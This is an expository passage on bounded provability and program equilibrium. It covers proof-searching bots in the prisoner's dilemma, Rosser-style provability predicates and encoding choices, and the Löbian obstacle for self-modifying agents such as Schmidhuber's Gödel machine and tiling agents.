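Critch's theorem applies to any theory that meets its assumptions, and Critch and colleagues don't choose a particular one. Duclaux and colleagues use a specific system, S, which is PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. A proof in S is a tree of formulas. Its length includes every symbol in the tree, so a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

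They prove an upper bound on the length of a proof's verification instead of assuming that it is short. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, much weaker than Critch's linear assumption. Ignoring constant factors, verifying a 100-symbol proof could take up to 100¹⁶, or 10³², symbols under this bound.

The bounded Löb theorem still holds, because its proof only has to verify short proofs. In the derivation above, m has to grow faster than log k, but it could be (log k)² instead of the square root of k. Then m¹⁶ is (log k)³², which is less than k once k is large enough.

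The requirement that k be "large enough" is demanding. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, (log k)³² stays below k only after k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This figure depends on one convenient choice of m and a generous upper bound, so the real threshold could be far lower. The proof DupocBot needs is also much shorter than its budget, since the proof's length grows only with log k. But no program could reach such a budget by checking every string, and Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do without running the searches.

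Their Lean 4 formalisation has about 159,000 lines of code and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The bound on the computation needed to check proofs, which is the bounded counterpart of D3, takes up 96,000 of those lines.

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, verified every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the agents. But the kernel can't check whether a definition means what its author intended, so readers still have to check ten definitions. They also have to trust the library of logic the work is built on.

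### DIMCID always defects

The bounded Löb theorem also exposed an error in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues. It concerns DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), a program that searches for a proof with at most k symbols of this conditional:

if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects

DIMCID defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise. The answer given to an exercise marked "easy" is that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. That seems natural, since CooperateBot never defects.

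Duclaux and colleagues prove that the answer is wrong when k, the maximum proof length in symbols, is large. Let d be "DIMCID defects". The conditional follows from d in a few steps, because d makes the "if" part false. So if d has a proof with at most k/2 symbols, and k is large enough to leave room for those steps, the conditional has a proof with at most k symbols. DIMCID then finds a proof and defects, which makes d true. The theory can prove all this, so by the bounded Löb theorem it proves d for every k above some threshold.

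The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID defects against any given opponent, including CooperateBot, once its budget is large enough. Critch and colleagues had used nearly the same argument to show that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot, but hadn't noticed that it works for every opponent. The result also settles the match between DupocBot and DIMCID, which they had left open. DupocBot defects for large budgets, since a sound theory can't prove that DIMCID cooperates.

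As in the 5-and-10 problem, the failure comes from a spurious conditional, which is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A similar program, CIMCIC, is safe. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", and defects otherwise. When CIMCIC finds a proof, it cooperates, so the "if" part is true and soundness guarantees that the opponent cooperates too. With large enough budgets, CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DupocBot.

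### When a program needs proof that a search failed

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but a failed search doesn't, so another program that relies on the failure has to prove it some other way. Writing out the whole search takes far more than k symbols. A shorter proof may exist, but Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that it doesn't always fit within k symbols.

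AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. This is the earlier agent that acts unless it can prove that it acts, with "defect" as the action. As before, a sound theory can't contain the proof AntiBot looks for, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate. So the search fails and AntiBot defects.

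Suppose that whenever a search with budget k fails, a proof of at most k symbols shows what the program does as a result. Then a proof of at most k symbols shows that AntiBot defects. But AntiBot searched for that proof and failed to find it, so the supposition is false.

AntiBot was built to cause this difficulty, but it also arises in a match between programs that were not. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

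Suppose CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot(k). The two texts differ, so a sound theory has no proof that they are the same, and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove this within k symbols. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search failed, so DupocBot has to prove, within k symbols, that a search with the same budget fails. If no such proof exists, DupocBot defects against an opponent that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues don't know whether one exists.

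The texts differ, so "the texts are the same" is false. We can conclude that it has no proof only if we assume that the theory proves no falsehood of this kind. A short proof that the texts are the same, combined with the theory's proof that they differ, would give a contradiction. To rule this out, DupocBot needs to establish that the theory has no contradiction within about k symbols.

Conversely, a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails can be extended by a few lines to prove that S has no contradiction of about k symbols. This is because a contradiction slightly shorter than k would let S prove anything within k symbols, including that the texts are the same. DupocBot can therefore cooperate only if S proves, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction within about k symbols.

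If proofs could be any length, DupocBot would defect against CupodTrollBot, because CupodTrollBot would cooperate if and only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. With a limit, DupocBot might cooperate. For any particular number of symbols, PA can prove that no proof of that length or shorter leads to a contradiction, so the outcome depends on whether this proof is short enough to fit within DupocBot's limit.

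### How long a proof of "no contradiction" must be

For a theory T, let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked how long the shortest proof of Con(n) in T is. He showed that its length is at least nᵉ for some positive number e, which may be much smaller than 1.

Pudlák explains that the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. Let D(n) be a sentence equivalent to "D(n) has no proof with at most n symbols". If the theory is consistent, D(n) is true and any proof of it has more than n symbols, as with AntiBot. If D(n) did have a proof within n symbols, the theory could verify that proof in E(n) symbols and so prove "not D(n)", which would give a contradiction of about E(n) symbols. So D(n) follows in a few steps from the statement "there is no contradiction within about E(n) symbols", and proving this statement must therefore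 take nearly n symbols. With the degree-16 bound for S, this argument gives e = 1/16. If verifying a proof takes fewer symbols, the lower bound is higher.

The shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived in at most n symbols is also much shorter than a list of every string up to that length. A proof with at most n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for each level of complexity some formula defines truth for the sentences up to that level. The theory can use this formula to show that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line can't be a contradiction. Pudlák used this method to prove that the length of the shortest proof grows no faster than a polynomial in n, for PA and for many theories with finitely many axioms.

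Better bounds are known for proofs that may use an extra rule for naming an object already proved to exist. With this rule, the lower bound is n/(log n)², up to a constant factor. For suitable theories with finitely many axioms, the upper bound is a constant times n. This upper bound doesn't cover PA, because PA has infinitely many axioms.

None of these results settles the match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, because the outcome depends on whether the proof fits within about n symbols, and growth rates alone don't determine that. For n = 1,000,000, the better lower bound is only about 2,500 symbols before the constant factor, which leaves plenty of room for a proof within a million. But even a linear upper bound might be 10 million symbols, which is too long.

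The length of a proof also depends on whether it can reuse lines. Pudlák's proofs can use an earlier line repeatedly, but proofs in S are trees, so a line must be derived again each time it is used. Pudlák warns that turning a proof into a tree can make it exponentially longer, so the upper bounds may not apply to S as they stand.

### Matches that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues study 12 programs, which gives 78 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. They settle 69 of these for large budgets. The other nine depend on whether some proof of this kind fits within the budget. In their tables they assume that it doesn't, but none of their theorems relies on this assumption.

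CupodBot against CIMCIC is one of the undecided matches. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within k symbols, both programs cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither search succeeds, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues identified these three possible outcomes. The later work shows that deciding which one occurs is at least as hard as the question about Con(n).

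A version of PrudentBot with a budget has the same problem. It must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and a DupocBot defects there only because its search fails. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within the budget, and otherwise defects against both.

The unlimited PrudentBot avoided this by using PA+1 for its second condition. According to Duclaux and colleagues, a program with a budget has no stronger system available and can only use a larger budget. A larger budget helps because S proves Con(n) for every particular n, so a DupocBot whose budget is sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's will find the proof it needs and cooperate.

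But a stronger theory would help too, if the programs didn't all have to use S. Pudlák notes that a theory that proves S is consistent can prove "S has no contradiction within n symbols" in about log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement. A DupocBot that searched for proofs in S plus the axiom "S is consistent" would therefore cooperate with CupodTrollBot at any large budget. If CupodTrollBot then adopted the same stronger theory, the original question would arise again.

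A program with a weaker theory than its opponent's is probably worse off. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory there is a stronger one whose Con(n) has no proofs of polynomial length in the weaker theory. If he is right, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out, a proof in the weaker theory could rule out only contradictions in the stronger theory that are much shorter than the proof itself. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects a proof soon.

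## Checking that the formula describes the intended program

Every result so far relies on a formula meant to stand for a program or a search. One test of such a formula is whether it has the right extension, which is the set of numbers it is true of. For example, a formula for "x is provable" should be true of the codes of PA's theorems and of no other numbers.

An agent that uses the formula in proofs needs more than a correct extension. If PA is consistent, the formulas "x = x" and "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1" are both true of every number. PA proves that the first holds for every x, but it can't prove this for the second, because it would then prove its own consistency. So what PA proves about a program depends on the formula's wording as well as its extension.

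### Rosser's predicate

Suppose a programmer wants to improve FairBot, whose unlimited proof search never ends against DefectBot. The new version goes through all proofs in order of their code numbers. It cooperates if it first finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it first finds a proof that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, it halts and defects.

This change replaces □S with a predicate that Rosser introduced to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem:

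□ᴿS: some number codes a proof of S, and no smaller number codes a proof of "not S"

If PA is consistent, □ᴿ and □ are true of the same sentences. When S has a proof, "not S" has none, so the extra clause in □ᴿ excludes nothing, and when S has no proof, both formulas are false of S. Testing them on particular sentences would therefore never reveal a difference.

PA can still prove different things about them. It can't prove that □(0 = 1) is false, since that is the statement that PA is consistent. But it can prove that □ᴿ(0 = 1) is false:

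1. PA proves "not 0 = 1". Let w₀ be the code of such a proof.
2. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than w₀, and PA can check that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.
3. So any number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 is larger than w₀, which codes a proof of "not 0 = 1".
4. Therefore □ᴿ(0 = 1) is false.

The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that the same holds for every sentence that PA refutes. For 0 = 1, this shows only that a proof of "not 0 = 1" comes before any proof of 0 = 1. That could also be true of an inconsistent theory, so the result is not the consistency proof that Gödel ruled out.

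Löb's theorem is false for □ᴿ. Since PA refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1), it proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If the theorem held, PA would also prove 0 = 1. So some step in the theorem's usual derivation must fail for □ᴿ. The diagonal lemma applies to every formula, and D1 still holds, because PA can confirm a proof of S and check that no smaller number codes a proof of "not S". Therefore D2 or D3 must fail.

D2 can fail because of the order of the proofs. Suppose S → T and S each have a proof that comes before any proof of its negation. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of T, but its code number is larger, and a proof of "not T" might come before it. This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA can't rule it out. Which conditions fail depends on how the code numbers order the proofs. According to the survey, Arai constructed one Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3, and Guaspari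 and Solovay constructed one that satisfies neither.

### What happens to the argument for cooperation

Two ordinary FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. For the improved FairBots, let p be "the first cooperates" and q be "the second cooperates". Their equations are:

- p ↔ □ᴿq
- q ↔ □ᴿp

These equations have both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as solutions. If p and q are both 0 = 0 (cooperation), PA proves the equations, because it proves □ᴿ(0 = 0) by D1. If p and q are both 0 = 1 (defection), PA also proves them, because it refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1). With the ordinary box, 0 = 1 isn't a solution, because PA would have to prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

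The argument from Löb's theorem no longer shows that the improved FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't follow that they defect. Their behaviour depends on which proof they find first. If PA proves neither that they cooperate nor that they defect, they run for ever.

Limiting proof length doesn't restore the argument. By the same four steps, PA proves for every k that if 0 = 1 passes Rosser's test with a proof of at most k symbols, then 0 = 1. If the bounded Löb theorem held for this predicate, 0 = 1 would be provable, so that theorem also fails here. DupocBot avoids the problem because it searches only for proofs of cooperation.

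PA+1 proves that □S and □ᴿS are equivalent for every S, since they can differ only if PA is inconsistent. Someone who trusts PA may therefore treat them as interchangeable without noticing. But a program that searches for proofs in PA can't use that equivalence.

### What it takes to express provability

Grabmayr's *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) considers three tests for whether a formula expresses provability, using terms from Halbach and Visser's *Self-reference in arithmetic* (2014). The first, Kreisel's condition, is that the theory proves the formula for exactly those sentences that the theory itself proves. The second is whether the formula obeys certain laws, such as D1 to D3. The third is whether the formula's structure resembles the definition of provability in ordinary mathematics.

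Rosser's predicate passes the first test but fails the second. The formula "x codes a sentence" passes the second test because it satisfies D1 to D3, but fails the first because it is also true of unprovable sentences. The third test is vague because a single idea can have several definitions. For example, consistency can mean that 0 = 1 has no proof, or that no sentence can be proved along with its negation.

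Halbach and Visser say the difficulty comes from three choices: the numbering, the formula for the property, and the construction of the self-referring sentence. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* adds that an early choice can restrict the later ones.

#### The formula

Mostowski's predicate is "some number codes a proof of S and does not code a proof of 0 = 1". It differs from ordinary provability only when S is 0 = 1. In that case it is a contradiction, so PA refutes it. For any other S, the second clause is redundant because a proof has only one last line. The predicate satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2.

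In *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960), Feferman kept the definition of a proof but changed the description of the axioms. A number meets the new description if it codes an axiom of PA and no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to that number. If PA is consistent, the second condition excludes no axioms. PA can also prove that each particular axiom meets the description, because it can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms.

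But PA can now prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms as described. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, so one of them has the largest code. That axiom meets the description only if it is consistent with all the axioms that have smaller codes, so the axioms used in the proof can't lead to a contradiction. D1 and D2 hold for the resulting provability predicate, so D3 must fail. A designer could easily write such a description for an agent that is meant to drop any axiom that leads to a contradiction.

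The cause is the clause "no contradiction follows", which means that a search never succeeds. If a description of the axioms has the "some number" form instead, Gödel's theorem applies. The survey gives a version of the theorem that covers every such description of a consistent extension of PA.

#### The numbering

Grabmayr describes a numbering that gives even numbers to PA's theorems and odd numbers to all other expressions. The formula "x is even" is then true of exactly the theorems' codes, and it satisfies D1 to D3. But PA proves that the code of 0 = 1 is odd, so Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem fail for this formula.

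They fail because the diagonal lemma fails when theorems of PA have even codes and all other sentences have odd codes. Suppose PA proved G ↔ "the code of G is odd" for some sentence G. If the code were odd, PA would prove that it is, and would therefore prove G. But then G would be a theorem, and its code would be even. If the code were even, G would be a theorem, but PA would also prove that the code is even and therefore refute G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

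No machine can compute this numbering, because a machine that did could decide which sentences are provable. Grabmayr argues that only computable numberings are acceptable and proves that Gödel's second theorem holds for all of them, given D1 to D3. This removes most of the problem for an agent, which has to compute with its codes. But for some theories, Grabmayr also constructs a numbering where a machine can perform many operations on codes but can't find the code of a sentence's negation. The second theorem fails there too, so a check that skips negation could miss the fault.

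The table compares these formulas, assuming that PA is consistent:

| Formula | True of exactly the theorems | D1 | D2 | D3 | PA proves it false of 0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary provability | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rosser | yes | yes | at least one of D2 and D3 fails | at least one of D2 and D3 fails | yes |
| Mostowski | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Feferman | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
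| "x is even", with the uncomputable numbering | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "x codes a sentence" | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

#### The self-referring sentence

*Self-reference Upfront* (Grabmayr and Visser, 2020) studies a stricter kind of self-reference than the diagonal lemma provides, in which the term t in a sentence A(t) stands for the code of A(t) itself.

The earlier argument used numerals made of strokes to show that a text can't contain the numeral for its own code number. With such numerals, the argument works for any numbering that gives each expression a larger code than its parts.

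The argument fails for shorter numerals. In the binary-style notation that Grabmayr and Visser use, the numeral for a million has at most 153 symbols, compared with 1,000,001 when written in strokes. Using this notation, they construct a computable numbering that still gives expressions larger codes than their parts, yet for every formula A(x) there is a number n that codes the sentence A(n).

For ordinary provability, the construction usually doesn't matter, because Löb's theorem makes all solutions of an equation such as A ↔ □A equivalent. It does matter for A ↔ □ᴿA, which both 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 satisfy, although neither refers to itself in any ordinary sense. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* cites work by Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye on how to distinguish genuine self-reference from accidental solutions. Grabmayr and Visser show that the consistency of certain theories of truth can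 also depend on the numbering, even among numberings that meet their requirements for being reasonable.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. If both have the same budget k, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other.

Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to settle the match between them. In their system S, the axiom about the action constants, c_C for "cooperate" and c_D for "defect", doesn't specify which is 0 and which is 1. Exchanging the constants throughout any proof in S gives another proof with the same number of symbols, because logical steps remain valid, the axioms of PA don't contain the constants, and S includes the action axiom in both orders. So a sentence has a proof within k symbols exactly when its mirror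 image does.

The outcome follows in a few steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot".
2. CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the mirror image of DupocBot's sentence.
3. So both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound.
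5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which we write as (D, C).

This holds at every budget, and the argument does not use Löb's theorem. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does. S can prove both facts, but only in proofs longer than k symbols.

#### How sentences name the programs

Step 2 depends on how the sentences name the programs. Suppose DupocBot's code is 100 and CupodBot's is 140. With plain numerals as names, DupocBot searches for a proof of

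Run(140, 100, c_C)

Exchanging the constants gives Run(140, 100, c_D), which means that CupodBot defects against DupocBot. But CupodBot searches for a proof of Run(100, 140, c_D). Exchanging the constants doesn't change the numerals, so the mirrored proof is about the wrong program.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore use names that contain the constants. Their function reval(u, w, x) takes the program with code x and replaces action 0 with u and action 1 with w throughout. The names are:

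- DupocBot: reval(c_C, c_D, 100)
- CupodBot: reval(c_D, c_C, 100)

If c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, the first name refers to program 100 itself, and the second refers to program 140, which is program 100 with its actions swapped. Swapping c_C and c_D in either name gives the other. Sentences inside a provability formula also need names of this kind, because a program may search for a proof about what is provable.

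Plain numerals would also prevent S from proving that CooperateBot returns c_C, because CooperateBot's program returns a particular number, say 0, and S doesn't specify whether c_C is 0 or 1. No program could prove what any opponent does. DupocBot and CupodBot would still end with (D, C), but DupocBot would also defect against CooperateBot, however large its budget. An axiom that c_C is 0 would fix this, but its mirror image, "c_D is 0", would be false, so the symmetry argument would fail.

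#### Other encodings

The argument fails for plain numerals, but the outcome might still be the same. If we use plain numerals and add the axiom that c_C is 0, soundness leaves three possibilities. If DupocBot finds its proof, both cooperate. If CupodBot finds its proof, both defect. If neither does, the outcome is again (D, C).

In either of the first two cases, a program proves within k symbols that a search with the same budget fails. As in DupocBot's match with CupodTrollBot, a few more lines would turn this into a proof that the theory has no contradiction within about k symbols. So with large budgets, this encoding can change the outcome only if the theory has such a short proof of its own limited consistency. Whether it has one is the open question from the previous section.

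The symmetry also requires equal budgets. If DupocBot's budget is far larger than CupodBot's, CupodBot can't prove that DupocBot's search fails, because any such proof is too long, so CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot can write out CupodBot's whole search within its budget, so it proves that CupodBot cooperates, and it cooperates too. If CupodBot's budget is far larger, DupocBot can't prove that CupodBot's search fails, so DupocBot defects. CupodBot proves that DupocBot defects, and it defects too.

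The same symmetry in S shows that two improved FairBots run for ever against each other. Their rule amounts to "find the first proof that the opponent takes some action, and take the same action", which is its own mirror image. If S proved that such a program cooperates with its copy, it would also prove that the program defects. S is sound, so it proves neither, and both programs search without end. An ordinary FairBot isn't its own mirror image, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

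### A procedure for checking an encoding

These examples suggest five questions to ask about a formula before relying on it.

1. **Do the true outputs follow?** Run the program on a few inputs and check that the theory proves each result, starting with an easy one such as CooperateBot's. If there is a proof budget, check the lengths too. With stroke numerals as names, any sentence about DupocBot(k) would be too long for its budget, so DupocBot would defect even against CooperateBot.

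2. **Does the theory refute the other outputs?** It should prove that CooperateBot doesn't defect, for example. One remedy for Robinson arithmetic was to add "no smaller number codes a halting run" to the Run formula. That clause resembles Rosser's, but it is harmless in PA, because PA proves that two halting runs of the same program on the same input never disagree. PA can't prove that two proofs never contradict each other, so Rosser's clause changes what it can prove.

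3. **Do the derivability conditions hold for this predicate?** Prove them for the search that the program actually carries out, including its stopping rule and its description of the axioms. The proof of Löb's theorem in *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses D2 twice and D3 once, so a predicate that lacks either condition needs a separate argument. The diagonal lemma also has to hold, which requires a numbering where a machine can carry out substitution.

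4. **Can the theory prove that programs with the same behaviour are equivalent?** Searches for □S and □ᴿS succeed on the same sentences, but PA can't prove this, so a proof in PA can't replace one with the other. Similarly, if an encoding prevents an agent from proving A() = B() for Nesov's predictor B, the agent may treat the prediction as independent of its choice.

5. **Which results survive a change of coding?** Grabmayr discusses a test for numberings proposed by Smith, which asks whether programs can translate codes into a standard numbering and back. If they can, results that need only D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma carry over once we rewrite the predicate for the new codes, though a budget threshold may change. DupocBot's safety against exploitation depends only on soundness, so it holds at every budget in any encoding that describes the programs correctly.

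The proof of (D, C) at every budget is more fragile because it requires mirrored proofs to have exactly equal lengths. It would fail if c_C counted as one symbol and c_D as two. The Lean proof doesn't remove this dependence, because the ten definitions readers must check include the measure of proof length and the names of programs and formulas.

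## Describing a machine that can rewrite itself

Every program described so far stays the same while it runs, so a sentence can name one fixed program. A machine that can overwrite its own instructions needs a different description, because it may have replaced the named program by the time it acts. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a detailed design for such a machine, called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful.

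### The axioms of a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes the machine by one string of bits, s. The string holds everything in memory: the clock, the latest input, the current output and the program p. The hardware changes the string once per cycle by a fixed rule F:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Env is the state of the environment. F serves the same purpose as the step formula for ordinary programs. The program is now part of the state, so it can change, and only F stays fixed.

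At the start, p contains an ordinary problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, and a proof searcher. The searcher uses six groups of axioms, which p also contains:

| Axioms about | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each cycle changes the bits | If the instruction pointer holds n and there is no jump, it holds n + 1 in the next cycle |
| Rewards | What counts as reward, and what each operation costs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 read 11 |
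| Environment | How inputs depend on earlier outputs | Inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a given set |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and operations on strings | x + 0 = x |
| Initial state | The bits at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | The expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life |

The axioms describe the proof searcher because they specify the machine's initial state, and the bits at cycle 1 include the searcher's code and the axioms themselves. The axioms can describe themselves without circularity because p only needs a procedure that reconstructs the initial bits, just as a program can print its own text. With the hardware axioms, the searcher can then prove what it will do at each cycle.

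Only three instructions can add a line to a proof. One quotes an axiom, another applies a rule of logic, and the third, state2theorem, turns an observation into a theorem. If the machine calls state2theorem at cycle 7,770,000, for example, it might add "at cycle 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 read 1001". The theorem refers to a later cycle because the machine needs time to check and read the bits. With state2theorem, the machine doesn't have to deduce what it can look up. However, some bits, such as those in the instruction pointer, change because the machine is reading them. So state2theorem first checks whether the bits will stay the same, and adds nothing if they won't.

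### What the machine must prove before a rewrite

The searcher looks for a new program, called switchprog, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. Switchprog may overwrite all of p. A single bit, the switchbit, determines whether the machine runs it, and the machine sets this bit to 1 only after proving a target theorem:

utility with the switchbit at 1 in cycle t > utility with the switchbit at 0 in cycle t

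The right side covers everything that would happen if the machine kept searching, including any better rewrite it might find later. A proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal. The comparison also stops the machine from giving itself an easier goal, because it would have to prove that switching goals is better by the standards of its current goal.

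The machine resembles Fallenstein's meliorizer, which keeps to a default unless it proves that something else is better. Misleading conditionals can make a meliorizer fail. But the machine's target theorem compares the futures that follow from the state at cycle t when one bit is set to 1 and when it is set to 0, which is different from a conditional about what the machine does. A proof that the machine leaves the bit at 0 implies nothing about the edited state where the bit is 1, so the derivation from the 5-and-10 problem can't start.

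This has the same drawback as the earlier repair that used copies. Editing one bit leaves everything else as it was, including a forecast that a predictor has already made. In Newcomb's problem, once the predictor had finished, the machine would calculate no benefit from becoming a program that takes only the closed box.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if the machine has a limited life in a fully known environment, because the comparison is then a finite calculation, and a consistent theory can't prove the wrong answer. If the comparison covers an unlimited future, a consistent theory can still prove something false, so the axioms have to be sound.

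The machine also has to find the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, giving shorter programs more time, rather than going through proofs in order of length. In a language with two instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about a millionth of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes a billion steps or more. A short program can write a long proof, so this search can still be far faster than trying every string.

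### Where self-trust fails

Some rewrites are easy to justify, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the gain in speed is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating how much reward it will earn in its life.

A successor that will act on proofs the machine hasn't seen is much harder to approve. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites too, so the machine needs no higher level of supervision. He describes the theorem correctly but doesn't show that the machine can prove it. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Löb's theorem shows how serious this limit is.

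Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 with a simpler agent, the earlier satisficer, which acts only if it has a proof that it will reach its goal. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced their paper. Let the goal be that no harm ever happens, and let safe(b) be the sentence "action b never leads to harm". The agent is trying to build a successor with the same rule and the same theory, PA.

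The agent can't predict what its successor will do, particularly if the successor is cleverer, which is the case that Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, address. But it does know the successor's rule, so it would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes action b only if PA proves safe(b).
2. If PA proves safe(b), then b is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

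Line 1 follows from the successor's program. Line 2 is □safe(b) → safe(b), and the agent needs it for every action b. By Löb's theorem, PA proves line 2 only for actions that PA already proves safe.

This limit matters even though those are the only actions the successor will take. Suppose PA proves that b₁ is safe and that b₂ isn't. If PA is consistent, the successor will never take b₂. But to prove line 2 for b₂, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of safe(b₂), and so prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't approve the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the Löbian obstacle and describes it as a failure to justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

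If the successor has a proof budget and considers only proofs of at most k symbols, PA can prove line 2 for any particular k and b by checking the whole search. But, as with DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, a proof that a search fails may not fit within k symbols. An agent can therefore trust a successor whose search is much shorter than its own, whereas a self-improving machine needs to trust successors that search further.

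### A chain of weaker theories

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove for every b that if PA proves safe(b), then safe(b) is true. If safe(b) were false, harm would occur at some particular step, and PA could prove this by calculation. If PA also proved safe(b), it would be inconsistent, contradicting the added axiom. PA+2 can prove the same about PA+1, and so on.

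Suppose the first agent uses PA+3:

| Agent | Its theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+3 | One that uses PA+2 |
| 2 | PA+2 | One that uses PA+1 |
| 3 | PA+1 | One that uses PA |
| 4 | PA | None that uses all of PA |

Agent 4's one remaining option is to approve a successor that uses a finite set of PA's axioms, since PA can prove any such set consistent. Each later successor needs a smaller set, so the chain eventually ends. Starting with PA+1,000,000 only delays the end by about a million rewrites.

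Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it. An agent with PA+2 can prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but its successor can't.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from 2013, Fallenstein showed that the chain doesn't have to end. One way to build such a chain uses the set theory ZFC. If ZFC is inconsistent, let k be the code of its first proof of a contradiction. Theory number n is PA plus this axiom:

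if k exists, then PA+(k − n) is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, k doesn't exist, so all these axioms are true. Each theory can also prove that the next one is consistent, by considering two cases:

- If k exists, then PA+(k − n) is consistent. That theory includes the axiom that PA+(k − n − 1) is consistent, which gives everything in theory n + 1.
- If k doesn't exist, then ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything that theory n + 1 proves, so theory n + 1 is consistent.

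The chain counts down from a number that never appears, so it never reaches the bottom. But each theory is weaker than the one before, and the agents have to rely on ZFC being consistent.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

#### Trusting too much

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what happens when an agent simply assumes that its successors' proofs are right. They build on Orseau and Ring (2012), who in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* treat an agent as something that its environment computes and can modify, so the agent's future versions are an ordinary part of the world. In a model based on formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares find that naive approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle or let an agent put off an important task forever, a failure they call the procrastination paradox.

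For example, suppose someone has to press a button, but it doesn't matter on which day. Each day, the agent can press it or leave it for tomorrow's version, but it may do either only if it proves that the button will be pressed eventually. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's version will also act only on such a proof, and that the proof will be correct, so it leaves the button alone. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

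A finite chain of weaker theories prevents this. The last agent has no successor it can trust, so it has to press the button itself. (Passing on this task takes slightly more than consistency, because each theory must trust the next about sentences of the form "on some day, the button is pressed".)

#### Comparing the successor with oneself

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* replaces trust in a successor with a comparison between the successor and the current program. Program X hands control to program Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept itself, because no program loses sooner than itself, and it can accept any program that PA proves will never lose.

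To see why X never loses, suppose its own moves are harmless and handing over to Y takes one step. X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, Y can't lose in one step either. X could lose in two steps only if Y could lose in one, so X can't lose in two steps. Then neither can Y, and the same argument extends to any number of steps.

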